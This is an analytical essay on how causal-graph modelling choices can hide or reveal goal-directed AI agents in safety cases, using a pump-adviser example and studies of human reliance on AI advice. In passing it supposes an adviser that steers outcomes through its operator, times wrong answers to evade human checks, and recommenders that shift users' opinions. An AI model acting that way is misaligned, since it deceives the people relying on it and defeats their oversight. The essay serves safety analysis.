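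They are right that a principle is needed, but it doesn't follow that one principle is as good as another. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that a goal ranking all outcomes equally makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantive ones. Experiments can rule out many of the less trivial goals. If somebody opens a window in winter, a working thermostat turns up the heating and a broken one does not, so the goal of keeping the room at 20° predicts only the working thermostat's behaviour.

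Abel and colleagues' last premise is that whether a system counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour matter. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts. They quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to.

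Zadeh's remark suggests that we can avoid the conflict by saying what the system adapts to. The honest pump adviser adapts to the sensor readings but not to the operator's rule, so two people who seem to disagree about whether it is adaptive may only need to say which of these they mean. A safety argument about whether the adviser steers events must address how it responds to the operator's rule.

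Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the reference frame because the conditions for agency depend on it. They describe their argument as philosophical, and give neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one criterion might be how well it predicts or explains behaviour.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that, for many systems, at least two frames give different verdicts. Every frame that a reasonable person would defend might still give the same verdict about a particular adviser. For instance, if no change to the operator, the pumps or the supply ever altered the adviser's answers, its supporters and critics would have trouble finding a sensible frame in which it was trying to keep the water running.

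### The objection that agency becomes a matter of perspective

Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence. They argue that it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so that agency could no longer be an objective feature of anything. Under their own criterion, only a system that changes its own rules can be an agent. Leaving out random noise, they distinguish a fixed rule from a self-changing one as follows:

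```
Fixed rule:           R(t) = T[ I(t) ]
Self-changing rule:   R(t) = T_t[ I(t) ]   and   T_(t+1) = G( T_t, R(t) )

I  the input          T  the rule that turns input into response
R  the response       G  the way each response alters the next rule
```

A defender of frame-dependence can reply that this criterion also depends on a frame. *G* never changes, so if the modeller counts the current rule *T* as part of the system's memory, the whole system follows one fixed rule with a larger memory. It then falls outside the class that can contain agents.

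Kagan and colleagues do this themselves with the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. It responds differently to the same voltage at different times, but they call its rule fixed because they treat the resistance as an internal state and the equations governing it never change. Their example of a self-changing system is a memristor with two additional quantities, which adjust the strength and offset of its input. These quantities also follow fixed equations, but Kagan and colleagues count the adjustment as a change of rule. Likewise, the adviser with the record has a fixed rule if we treat the record as memory, and a self-changing one if we treat the record as part of the rule.

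Their distinction has some merit because the two additional quantities change much more slowly than the resistance, which is a measurable fact about the device. But someone still has to decide how much more slowly a quantity must change to belong to the rule.

Their classification of thermostats also depends on where the boundary is drawn. They put ordinary on/off thermostats in the lowest class, which has no memory, and "bang-bang" thermostats in the middle class, as examples of feedback control. But a bang-bang controller also just switches between fully on and fully off. In their simulation of the ordinary thermostat, an external signal flips the switch at regular intervals regardless of the input. A modeller who included the room and its effect on the switch would presumably have a feedback system and put it in the middle class.

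Other realists look for a boundary that the system itself creates. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that statistically separate a system from its surroundings, become meaningful only after someone has identified a self-maintaining living organisation. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to modelling agents from the outside, as Kenton and colleagues do, because the interpretation may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. It proposes basing agency on self-determination instead.

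Definitions like these may well be more stable, but they answer a different question. The pump adviser does not maintain itself as an organism does, so it would presumably not be an agent under the definition in *A Matter of Time*, but the waterworks managers would still need to know whether the adviser would change its answers to get around the operator.

### Relative and arbitrary

A verdict is *relative* if it is incomplete until someone states the frame, and *arbitrary* if there is no reason to prefer one frame to another. Abel and colleagues' premises support the claim that verdicts are relative, but their wording often suggests that verdicts are also arbitrary. In some cases, though, one frame is clearly better than another.

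In actor-critic learning, a common way to train AI systems, a critic predicts the reward for each possible action and an actor uses those predictions to pick one. The critic aims only to predict accurately and the actor aims only to follow the critic, yet together they pursue the reward. An honest forecaster and an obedient operator could similarly pursue a goal together that neither pursues alone.

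Kenton and colleagues compare two simplified graphs of this system. One treats the actor as an ordinary variable instead of an agent, so an analyst who trusted it would conclude that the system is not trying to influence the reward. They call this graph incorrect, because their procedure would show that the actor adapts. The other graph leaves out the critic and shows a single agent that chooses actions to obtain reward. They call it accurate but less detailed.

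Jørgensen and colleagues supply the proof missing from this second judgement by showing that the coarser graph correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed one. They also prove that if the rules behind a variable in the detailed graph never respond to any other rule, a coarser graph cannot turn that variable into a non-trivial agent. This holds provided that the coarser graph gets the effects of interventions right, that each of its own interventions corresponds to a detailed one, and that it keeps every distinction among the variable's inputs. An adviser whose rule is fixed in this sense remains a non-agent in all such graphs. If a graph merges the adviser and the operator into one variable, the guarantee applies only if the operator's rule is also fixed.

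A frame can also misrepresent what a system controls. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, measures control as how much information a system's actions can transmit to its later surroundings. In one toy example, an external schedule determines what happens. Modeling the schedule as the system's own choice gives the system 1 bit of control, while modeling it as external gives 0. Tsiokos accepts that such measurements are relative to the chosen outcome and time span, but the 1-bit model is still wrong because the system has no choice to make.

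Physics offers another example of a concept that depends on how we describe a system but is still subject to physical limits. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) defines an agent as a system whose own causes we ignore when we describe its effects. A gas warms up when a person compresses it with a piston or when wind pushes it down a mountain, and in describing the gas we can treat either the person or the wind as the agent. But choosing one of *N* alternatives generates log₂ *N* bits of information, and Rovelli argues that this requires an increase in entropy. In his model, an agent at the same temperature as its surroundings cannot choose at all. His broadest notion of an agent includes a meteorite that hits the Moon, so we cannot use it to determine whether an adviser has goals.

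An agency verdict depends on the frame, much as velocity does. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and the observer cannot change either one. Stating the frame likewise makes an agency verdict something people can check. "The adviser is not an agent" is incomplete because it leaves out the frame. A checkable version is "In a graph of the fault, the answer, the repair and the supply, the adviser does not change its answers for the sake of the water supply when the operator's rule changes."

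The comparison with velocity fails in two ways that matter for safety cases. First, there is no general rule for converting agency verdicts from one graph to another, whereas anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one velocity into the other by adding or subtracting 30. The results of Jørgensen and colleagues cover only graphs that are related in particular ways. Second, if a graph contains just the fault and the adviser's answer, we can't calculate from it how the adviser would respond to a different operator.

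The other difference is that physics treats all frames in steady motion as equally good, whereas a causal graph can leave out what the question is about. The managers asked about the water supply, so a developer who ends the graph at the adviser's answer has left it out and cannot defend the verdict by saying that every verdict is relative to some frame.

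## Leaving out outcomes, inputs or the human operator

The pump adviser scores 0.37 for the water supply when the graph includes the fault, the answer, the repair and the supply. Even if every number in the model is correct, removing a single variable can reduce this score to 0. It can also stop the adaptation test from identifying an adviser that would change its answers to keep the water running.

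### Ending the graph at the answer

A developer who ends the graph at the adviser's answer keeps only the fault (S) and the answer (A). The graph then omits the supply, and the adviser cannot affect the fault, so the score is 0.

The adaptation test cannot find an agent in this graph either, however the adviser behaves. The answer counts as a decision only if there is a terminal edge into its rule, and a terminal edge must disappear once the answer stops affecting anything. Here the answer never affected anything, so no edge can meet that condition. Under Kenton and colleagues' definitions, their procedure therefore never labels a variable with no outgoing arrows as a decision.

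An investigator could add a variable for whether the answer is correct. The adviser scores 0.37 for correctness, the same as for the supply. The developer may reply that accuracy is a harmless goal, and perhaps it is, but the developer then has to argue in the safety case about which goals are harmless, instead of claiming that the adviser has no goals.

The graph can legitimately end at the answer if nobody acts on the answers, for example during a trial in which the operators never read the logged answers, or if the claim is only about accuracy. Once an operator repairs pumps based on the adviser's answers, the graph must include the supply to support a claim about it.

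### Leaving out the fault

An engineer may have a log of answers, repairs and outcomes but no record of which pump was at fault. The natural graph then runs from the answer to the repair to the supply. If an experimenter sets the answer from outside, the supply holds with probability 0.5 whichever pump the answer names, the same probability as when the engineer overrode the display. No policy in this graph does better than any other, so the score is 0.

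The adaptation test also fails if the model leaves out the fault, because the adviser's rule is then only how often it names each pump. If the operator starts doing the opposite of what the adviser says, the adviser may respond by naming the healthy pump. But the adviser still names each pump half the time, so the experimenter sees no change.

The score is exactly 0 only because the two pumps fail equally often. If pump 1 accounts for 70% of faults, the adviser names it 66% of the time, and naming it helps the supply more than naming pump 2 does. Leaving the fault out of the graph then gives a score of 0.05, while the full graph still gives 0.37.

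A reviewer can detect this omission from the log, because the fault affects both the answer and the supply. When the operator repaired pump 1, the supply held 90% of the time if the adviser had named pump 1 and 10% of the time if it had named pump 2. If the repair were the only link between the answer and the supply, those two figures would be equal.

The engineer could fix the mismatch by drawing an extra arrow from the answer to the supply. The new graph fits every record in the log and still gives a score of 0, because the supply held 86% of the time after either answer. But it also predicts that the supply will hold 86% of the time if somebody picks the answers at random, and the true figure is 50%. Twenty repairs with random answers should be enough to show that the graph is wrong. We would expect ten to succeed, and if the engineer's graph were right, ten or fewer successes would occur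 about once in 7,200 such experiments. About half of these repairs would fail, so it would be better to run them in a simulator than in a working plant.

A graph can legitimately leave out an input that affects the outcome only through the answer. The sensor readings are such an input, though omitting them changes the size of the score. Suppose the sensors point to the faulty pump 90% of the time and the adviser always names the pump they point to. With the readings in the graph, its answers are perfectly predictable and it gets the maximum score of 0.69. Without them, it gets 0.37. Both graphs correctly show the effect of each answer, so the omission doesn't undermine a claim that the score is or isn't zero. But a reviewer could wrongly take 0.37 to mean that the adviser was only moderately goal-directed.

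### Holding the rules fixed

A modeller can include all four variables and still treat the operator's 95% follow-rate and the behaviour of the pumps as fixed. The score stays at 0.37, but the adaptation test works by changing those rules. If they can't be changed, the test will find no agent, just as it found none in the mouse example drawn without mechanism variables.

An experimenter can make a subtler version of this mistake by changing the operator's rule too little. If the operator follows advice more than half the time, the best way to keep the water running is to name the faulty pump. An adviser with that goal would therefore give the same answers whether the operator complied 60% or 99% of the time. An experimenter who tried only realistic follow-rates would see no adaptation and might conclude that the adviser was not an agent. The experiment has to include a change that makes a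 different answer better, such as swapping the labels on the pumps so that an operator told to repair pump 1 goes to pump 2.

Treating a rule as fixed is reasonable if nothing in the deployment could change it, as with the physics of a broken pump. But the operator's rule can change when the waterworks hires a new operator or rewrites the manual.

The graph doesn't need a separate variable for the operator, though. In a graph with only the fault, the answer and the supply, the supply holds with probability 0.95 if the adviser is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. The score is again 0.37, and the adaptation test still works as long as the experimenter can change how the supply depends on the answer.

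| Variables in the graph | Score for the supply | Adaptation test, for an adviser that would protect the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, answer, repair, supply | 0.37 | Agent |
| Fault, answer | 0 | No agent |
| Answer, repair, supply | 0 | No agent |
| Fault, answer, supply | 0.37 | Agent |
| All four, with the operator's and supply's rules fixed | 0.37 | No agent |

### What the operator is in the model

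So far the operator has been a noisy channel that passes on 95% of the answers and reverses the rest, whether they are right or wrong. As a result, the supply holds 86% of the time, compared with 90% if the operator always obeyed.

An operator who can catch errors needs some evidence about the fault besides the advice. In the graph this is an arrow from the fault to the repair, and it takes two follow-rates to describe it:

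```
P(supply holds) = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

a  how often the adviser is right
r  how often the operator follows right advice
w  how often the operator follows wrong advice
```

This operator does better than one who always obeys the adviser only if they reject more wrong answers, (1 − a)(1 − w), than right ones, a(1 − r). When the adviser is right 90% of the time, the operator must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

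The supply holds with probability r if the adviser names the faulty pump and 1 − w if it names the healthy one. The adviser has no influence on the supply when these probabilities are equal. This happens if the operator ignores the advice, and also if the operator follows all right advice and no wrong advice. In the second case the supply always holds, so the adviser scores 0 for it. If the operator catches most errors but not all, the score is 0.37.

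A more realistic model gives the operator beliefs about the AI system advising them. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Carcassi and Cinà, 2026) models a person who uses a prediction to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule before acting. In the paper's example, an AI system predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. An oncologist who thinks the system learned from patients who had little treatment may prescribe heavy treatment, while one who thinks it learned from heavily treated patients may choose palliative care. In the paper's simulations, one mistaken prior belief was enough to make outcomes worse than with no prediction, even though the person reasoned perfectly from that belief. For an operator like this, adding a paragraph to the system's documentation is an intervention on their decision rule.

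The operator may also be someone who overrides the AI. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed learning systems whose supervisor may change the action they choose before it is carried out. Some learning algorithms ignore the overrides completely, and others try to varying degrees to avoid overrides that reduce their reward. Kenton and colleagues model the action carried out as a variable between the system's decision and its effects. Their procedure draws an edge from the override rule to the system's decision rule, because a system that pursues reward will generally do worse if it disregards what it knows about being overridden. The system needs to have learned how the supervisor tends to behave, but it doesn't need to predict each override.

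The pump operator has the same position in the graph as the override. The operator's power to refuse advice is not evidence for or against the adviser being an agent until someone tests whether the advice changes when the refusals change. A developer might still cite that power as evidence that the adviser is not an agent.

Finally, the operator and the AI may together form one agent. In the assistance game, the procedure wrongly merged the person and the robot into one agent. Kenton and colleagues trace the error to the last step, which groups decisions by the goals they serve. They suggest a later version might separate the two by checking whether the decision rules assigned to one agent depend on each other circularly.

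Until someone makes that repair, a verdict on the operator and the adviser together doesn't show which of them the goal comes from. A developer could say that the human is using the AI as a tool, while a critic could say that the AI is acting through the human. An experimenter can investigate this by making the operator follow a series of different rules, regardless of the operator's own preferences, and checking whether the adviser changes its answers for the sake of the supply.

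### The recommender that looked safe

The earlier dispute over a recommender system was of this kind, and the person acting on the output was the user. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) considers an algorithm that picks posts to get clicks. Its designers want it to suit each user's interests without polarising users to make their clicks easier to predict.

Everitt and colleagues defined an *instrumental control incentive*, which a system has on a variable if it can affect its utility through that variable. To test this for the user's opinion, we hold the post fixed and suppose that the opinion had responded to a different post. If the clicks would then differ, the system can affect its clicks through the opinion. This requires a path on the graph from the posts through the opinion to the clicks, which the original design has.

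To fix this, they rewarded the system for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions instead of for actual clicks. This removes the path, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to control the user's opinion and judged the design safe.

Kenton and colleagues objected that the source of the predictions matters, and a hypothetical example with two posts shows why. The system chooses either a calm or a polarising first post, and the second post is always the same. A calm first post gets a click with probability 0.3 and a polarising one with probability 0.2. The second post normally gets a click with probability 0.3, or 0.5 if the user has just seen the polarising post.

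Suppose developers fit the prediction model to records of users who saw both posts. It predicts 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 clicks for starting with the calm post and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for starting with the polarising one, so the system starts with the polarising post. If users stopped reacting to polarising content, refitting the model to new records would lower the second prediction to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The system would then start with the calm post, which shows that its choice depends on how its posts change users.

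Suppose instead that the developers fit the model to users who each saw only one post. The model predicts 0.6 for a calm post and 0.5 for a polarising one, whether or not polarising content changes anyone's opinions, so this system always starts with a calm post. Both systems maximise predicted clicks from a model of the user's original opinions, and both have the same ordinary graph. Only a graph with mechanism variables distinguishes them, because in the first system a path runs from the rule for how opinions change, through the rule for predicted clicks, to the rule for choosing posts.

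An earlier version of the analysis, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), partly answers this objection. It suggested learning the model by showing each user only one post, or by assuming that posts have independent effects. Kenton and colleagues accept that the 2021 paper probably intended something similar. But they object that the graph does not show this, and that developers commonly fit such models to past user data, which is the unsafe version. They conclude that this kind of graphical analysis is reliable only if no rule, except those behind decisions, responds to another rule.

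Even in the intended version, removing a system's incentive to change people may not stop it from changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tested a way of removing this incentive in a simulation where neural networks recommend topics to users. Users' preferences still drifted, though less than under ordinary training. Their preferences shifted faster when they saw the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topic often.

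Two pump advisers could differ in the same way as the two recommenders. Engineers could train one to predict which pump an inspector will find faulty, and the other to give answers after which the supply keeps running.

### How often people follow AI advice

Whether a developer may treat the operator as an independent check depends on how real people behave, which experiments in 2025 and 2026 have measured in several settings.

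Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or a wrong one. Their paper, *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, covers three experiments with 1,372 participants. Compared with having no assistant, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the assistant followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that having the assistant also made participants more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong.

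By the pump formula, an operator with these two follow-rates would keep the supply going 0.9 × 0.927 + 0.1 × 0.202 = 85% of the time, which is worse than the 90% from blind obedience. The operator would reject wrong advice less than three times as often as right advice, but with this adviser, checking helps only if that ratio is above nine. Checking at these rates would beat obedience only if the adviser were right less than about 73% of the time. The rates come from puzzles, though, and an operator who knows the machinery may do much better.

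PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that incentives and feedback helped somewhat in a further experiment with 450 people. Half received 20 cents for a correct response and were told immediately whether they were right, which raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

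People who approve an AI system's actions also catch few errors. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used a coding assistant that asked permission before running commands. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic check. Real users also approve most requests. According to Anthropic's usage data, they approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes, so how closely people check depends on what they are asked to approve.

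Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were less easily swayed, switching to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those switches replaced a right judgement with a wrong one and 29 did the reverse.

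Other studies find that people resist advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both West Point cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% and the cadets at 3.9%. But the cadets were no more willing to accept correct advice, so their lower rate may reflect general scepticism as much as skill at spotting errors.

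In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. This result is also a reason not to infer the operator's rule from how much operators say they trust a system.

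Self-reports of following advice are also hard to interpret. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships reported following its advice, and the rate was still above 60% for high-stakes advice. But 59.5% of a control group who had only talked about their hobbies also reported following its advice.

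Many people follow AI advice only partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed each of them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. 81% of participants revised their portfolios, moving about halfway towards the recommendation on average. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect.

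Advice can also affect an outcome through more than one person. In a field experiment covering over 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, but access lowered the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input.

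The chatbot never addressed those doctors, and a graph that ended with the patient's reaction would miss the change in prescribing. The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot was trying to change what doctors did. Chen and colleagues attribute its slant to developers' precautions against legal liability. An adviser built with a fixed level of caution could have the same effect without adapting to anything.

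A different hospital trial found no such influence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors whose patients had used a chatbot from notes by other doctors. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, although the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have decided anyway.

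### The operator as an independent check

These results do not support a single general rate at which people follow advice, whether 95% or any other figure. They also do little to justify leaving the operator out. People in the pension experiment kept their own judgement, but the advice still moved them a third of the way and so affected the outcome, and weak influence does not lower the score. To justify a graph with no arrow from the advice to the action, a developer would need a result like the one for donations, where advice made no detectable difference, and would have to find it in the deployment itself.

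Assuming that the operator's errors are independent of the adviser's can make a safety case greatly understate how often both fail. Suppose the adviser is wrong 10% of the time and a developer assumes that the operator misses one wrong answer in ten. The developer would calculate that both fail 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. If the operator instead follows 79.8% of wrong answers, as in the puzzle experiment, both fail 8.0% of the time. The figure is 5.8% if the operator rejects 42% of wrong answers, the rate that pay and feedback produced, and 8.6% if the operator rejects 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

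An operator also needs a way to check the system's advice. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh list four requirements for overseeing AI agents: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the ability to step in before a failure becomes serious. The pump operator has control, since nobody else touches the pumps, but cannot see the sensors and so has no way of knowing when to refuse the advice.

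Even a carefully measured catch rate can overstate how well an operator would catch deliberate errors, because experimenters don't choose or time the wrong answers to be hard to catch. An adviser that was trying to steer the outcome could save its wrong answers for the end of a long shift, when an operator who behaved like Anthropic's testers would have a refusal rate of about 5% instead of the average of 13.6%. A model that gives the operator one fixed catch rate assumes that the adviser does not choose when to give wrong answers, which is part of what the developer set out to prove.

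## Merging detailed variables into coarse ones

A modeller can keep every variable in the pump graph and still make the adviser look non-agentic by recording one of them too coarsely. Suppose the maintenance database has an outcome field that records only "a repair was made". The operator always repairs one pump or the other, so the entry is the same after every job. If the modeller uses this field in place of the water supply, nothing the adviser says can change the recorded outcome, so the goal-directedness score falls from 0.37 to 0.

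The adaptation test may still find the agent if the graph also records which pump the operator repaired. An adviser that protects the supply will then change its answers when the operator's rule reverses, and the procedure labels the repair as the adviser's goal. But if the modeller also merges "repaired pump 1" and "repaired pump 2" into "a repair was made", the adviser's answer affects nothing in the graph, and the procedure finds no agent.

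*Coarse-graining* means replacing detailed variables or values with fewer, broader ones, and every model does some of it. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) point out in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that a litre of gas contains about 10²² particles, so people who study gases use temperature and pressure instead of tracking each particle. The original pump graph reduces a water pressure that varies all day to "holds" or "fails". A reviewer therefore can't object to coarse-graining as such, and needs a way to tell harmless mergers from harmful ones.

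### Intervening first or merging first

Research on *causal abstraction* studies when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another. The standard that Rubenstein and colleagues propose compares two routes from a detailed intervention to a coarse result. On one route, we intervene in the detailed model and then coarsen the outcome. On the other, we first translate the intervention into coarse terms and then carry it out in the coarse model. The coarse model is faithful (they call it an *exact transformation*) if both routes always give the same probabilities:

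```
coarsen( P_detailed[ after i ] )  =  P_coarse[ after translate(i) ]

for every allowed intervention i on the detailed model
```

The translation must also ensure that if we can add one intervention to another in the detailed model, we can do the same with their coarse versions.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes 99 people voting on a proposition after a campaign that may run either or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model that replaces the individual votes with a total for each group will correctly predict the effect of running an advertisement. However, if somebody could also change the third voter's vote, it is unclear what intervention on a group total would match that change.

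The pump graph has a similar simplification with only two variables: whether the adviser is right and whether the supply holds. Suppose an experimenter always chooses the fault and the answer together. If both are pump 1, the adviser is right and the supply holds with probability 0.95 on either route. The coarse model is faithful for such interventions, and the adviser still scores 0.37 in it. But if an engineer makes the display show "pump 1" whatever the fault, the adviser is right half the time. The coarse model has no matching intervention, because it can only set "right" to yes or no.

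Whether a coarse model is faithful therefore depends on which interventions the modeller allows. Beckers and Halpern show that if the modeller allows no interventions and gives each model a single possible starting situation, any two models are exact transformations of each other, even if they are unrelated. In their stricter definitions, the way states are merged determines how interventions are translated, so the modeller can't choose the translation separately. The strictest, *constructive abstraction*, also requires each coarse variable to summarise its own separate group of detailed variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats this as the central notion and describes it as particularly useful for AI models. One reason to want separate groups, given in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), is that we can't tell from agreement under interventions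 where in the detailed model each coarse variable is represented.

Few real mergers are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) allows the two routes to differ, but the size of the difference depends on how the modeller measures distance between outcomes. A measure that put a failed water supply close to a working one would make a poor model of the pumps look accurate.

### Total cholesterol

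A well-known failure of this standard comes from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that changed it, but some trials found that higher cholesterol increased the risk and others found that it reduced it. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a hypothetical version:

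| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In Spirtes and Scheines's example, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, and the overall probability of heart disease is 0.48. A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium may lower the probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on the drug. Observational data would not predict either result, because 61% of the people who already have medium cholesterol have heart disease. They add that a randomised trial would give a single result, with nothing to show that it depended on how the doctors had changed the total.

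The same merger can be harmless for one outcome and unsafe for another, so a modeller can justify it only for a stated outcome. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 for both kinds of medium cholesterol, so it doesn't matter which drug the doctor uses. But the example includes another disease, which HDL alone causes, and its probability is 0.9 if the medium total comes from high HDL and 0.2 if it comes from high LDL.

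At the waterworks, "set the follow-rate to 50%" is ambiguous in the same way. One operator might toss a coin to decide whether to follow each piece of advice. Another might recognise and reject all the wrong advice but, out of distrust, also reject four-ninths of the right advice. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the second operator also follows half of its advice, since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

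An adviser that aimed to protect the supply would have no reason to change its answers for the first operator, because its answers don't affect the supply. With the second operator, the supply keeps going with probability 5/9 if the adviser names the faulty pump and with certainty if it names the healthy one, so the adviser would switch to naming the healthy pump. If an experimenter reports only that the follow-rate was 50% and that the adviser did not adapt, we can't interpret the result, because we don't know which operator the adviser had.

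### Faithful models that lose the verdict

A coarse model can pass the two-route test and still give the wrong impression about agency. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping variables that affect nothing else in the graph always gives an exact transformation. In the pump graph, the supply affects nothing else, so a modeller can drop it. The repair then affects nothing else either, so the modeller can drop that too. The remaining graph, which contains only the fault and the answer, is an exact transformation of the full graph, even though the score has fallen from 0.37 to 0.

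The theorem is useful because it lets scientists study part of a system without modelling everything that part affects. But it only guarantees that the simpler model is right about the variables that remain. The short graph can therefore be correct without predicting anything about the water supply.

The modeller can also leave out the fault without making the model inaccurate. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in a graph without cycles, a modeller may remove any variable that nobody intervenes on, provided that the remaining variables can share unexplained causes. A graph that omitted the fault but marked a hidden common cause of the answer and the supply would match both the engineer's log and the results of an experiment that set the answers at random, yet the adviser would still score 0 in it.

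A safety case therefore needs a model that is faithful, includes the target variable, and keeps apart the outcomes that matter. The theory does not supply the last two requirements. Rubenstein and colleagues say that they offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model, and Beckers and Halpern accept that the differences that count as inessential may depend on the application. The theorem of Jørgensen and colleagues limits when a coarser graph can create an agent, but it does not rule out a coarser graph that hides one.

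### Agents that only the coarse model shows

A detailed model can also hide an agent, so a safety case should not always use the most detailed model available. The bandit program that Kenton and colleagues describe, which repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, shows that even a little detail can do this. Suppose machine A pays out 70% of the time and machine B 30%. The program picks a machine at random in the first round, stays with it after a win and switches after a loss. In the second round, it picks A with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7.

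If an experimenter swaps the payout rates in the second round only, the program cannot find out before it chooses, so the probability remains 0.7. If the experimenter swaps them in both rounds, the probability falls to 0.3. A modeller who gives each round its own variables and changes only the second round's payout rates sees no adaptation. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm cannot analyse the full two-round graph. It stops with an error because it requires that only other rules affect a rule, and here the first round's choice and reward affect the rule for choosing in the second. If the modeller merges the rounds, the algorithm labels the choice of machine as a decision and the reward as its goal.

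This merger also depends on the allowed interventions. Changing the merged payout rule changes it in both rounds, so the merged graph cannot represent a change to only one round. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of linear systems that settle into equilibrium. They show that a model of the final state is faithful to the step-by-step model if every intervention holds its variable fixed at all times.

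In the actor-critic example, the modeller merges parts of a system instead of time steps. The actor follows the critic's predictions of reward. Suppose action 1 earns a reward 80% of the time and action 2 earns it 30% of the time. The critic learns these rates and the actor picks action 1. If an experimenter then swaps the rates, the actor changes to action 2 if both parts can learn, but stays with action 1 if the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed.

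Kenton and colleagues' procedure holds everything else fixed in this way when it tests for direct connections. It therefore shows that the critic responds to how actions lead to rewards and that the actor responds only to the critic. It correctly identifies two agents, neither of which has the reward itself as its goal.

In the graph that wrongly treats the actor as an ordinary variable, no path from the critic's predictions to its goal of accuracy passes through the state of the environment or the reward. An incentive analysis like the one Everitt and colleagues applied to the recommender therefore misleadingly finds no incentive to control either. That method covers only single agents, so it does not apply to the correct two-agent graph, and Kenton and colleagues say researchers would need a new concept to capture the joint influence of the actor and the critic. In the coarser graph without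 the critic, the existing method does find an incentive to control both the state and the reward.

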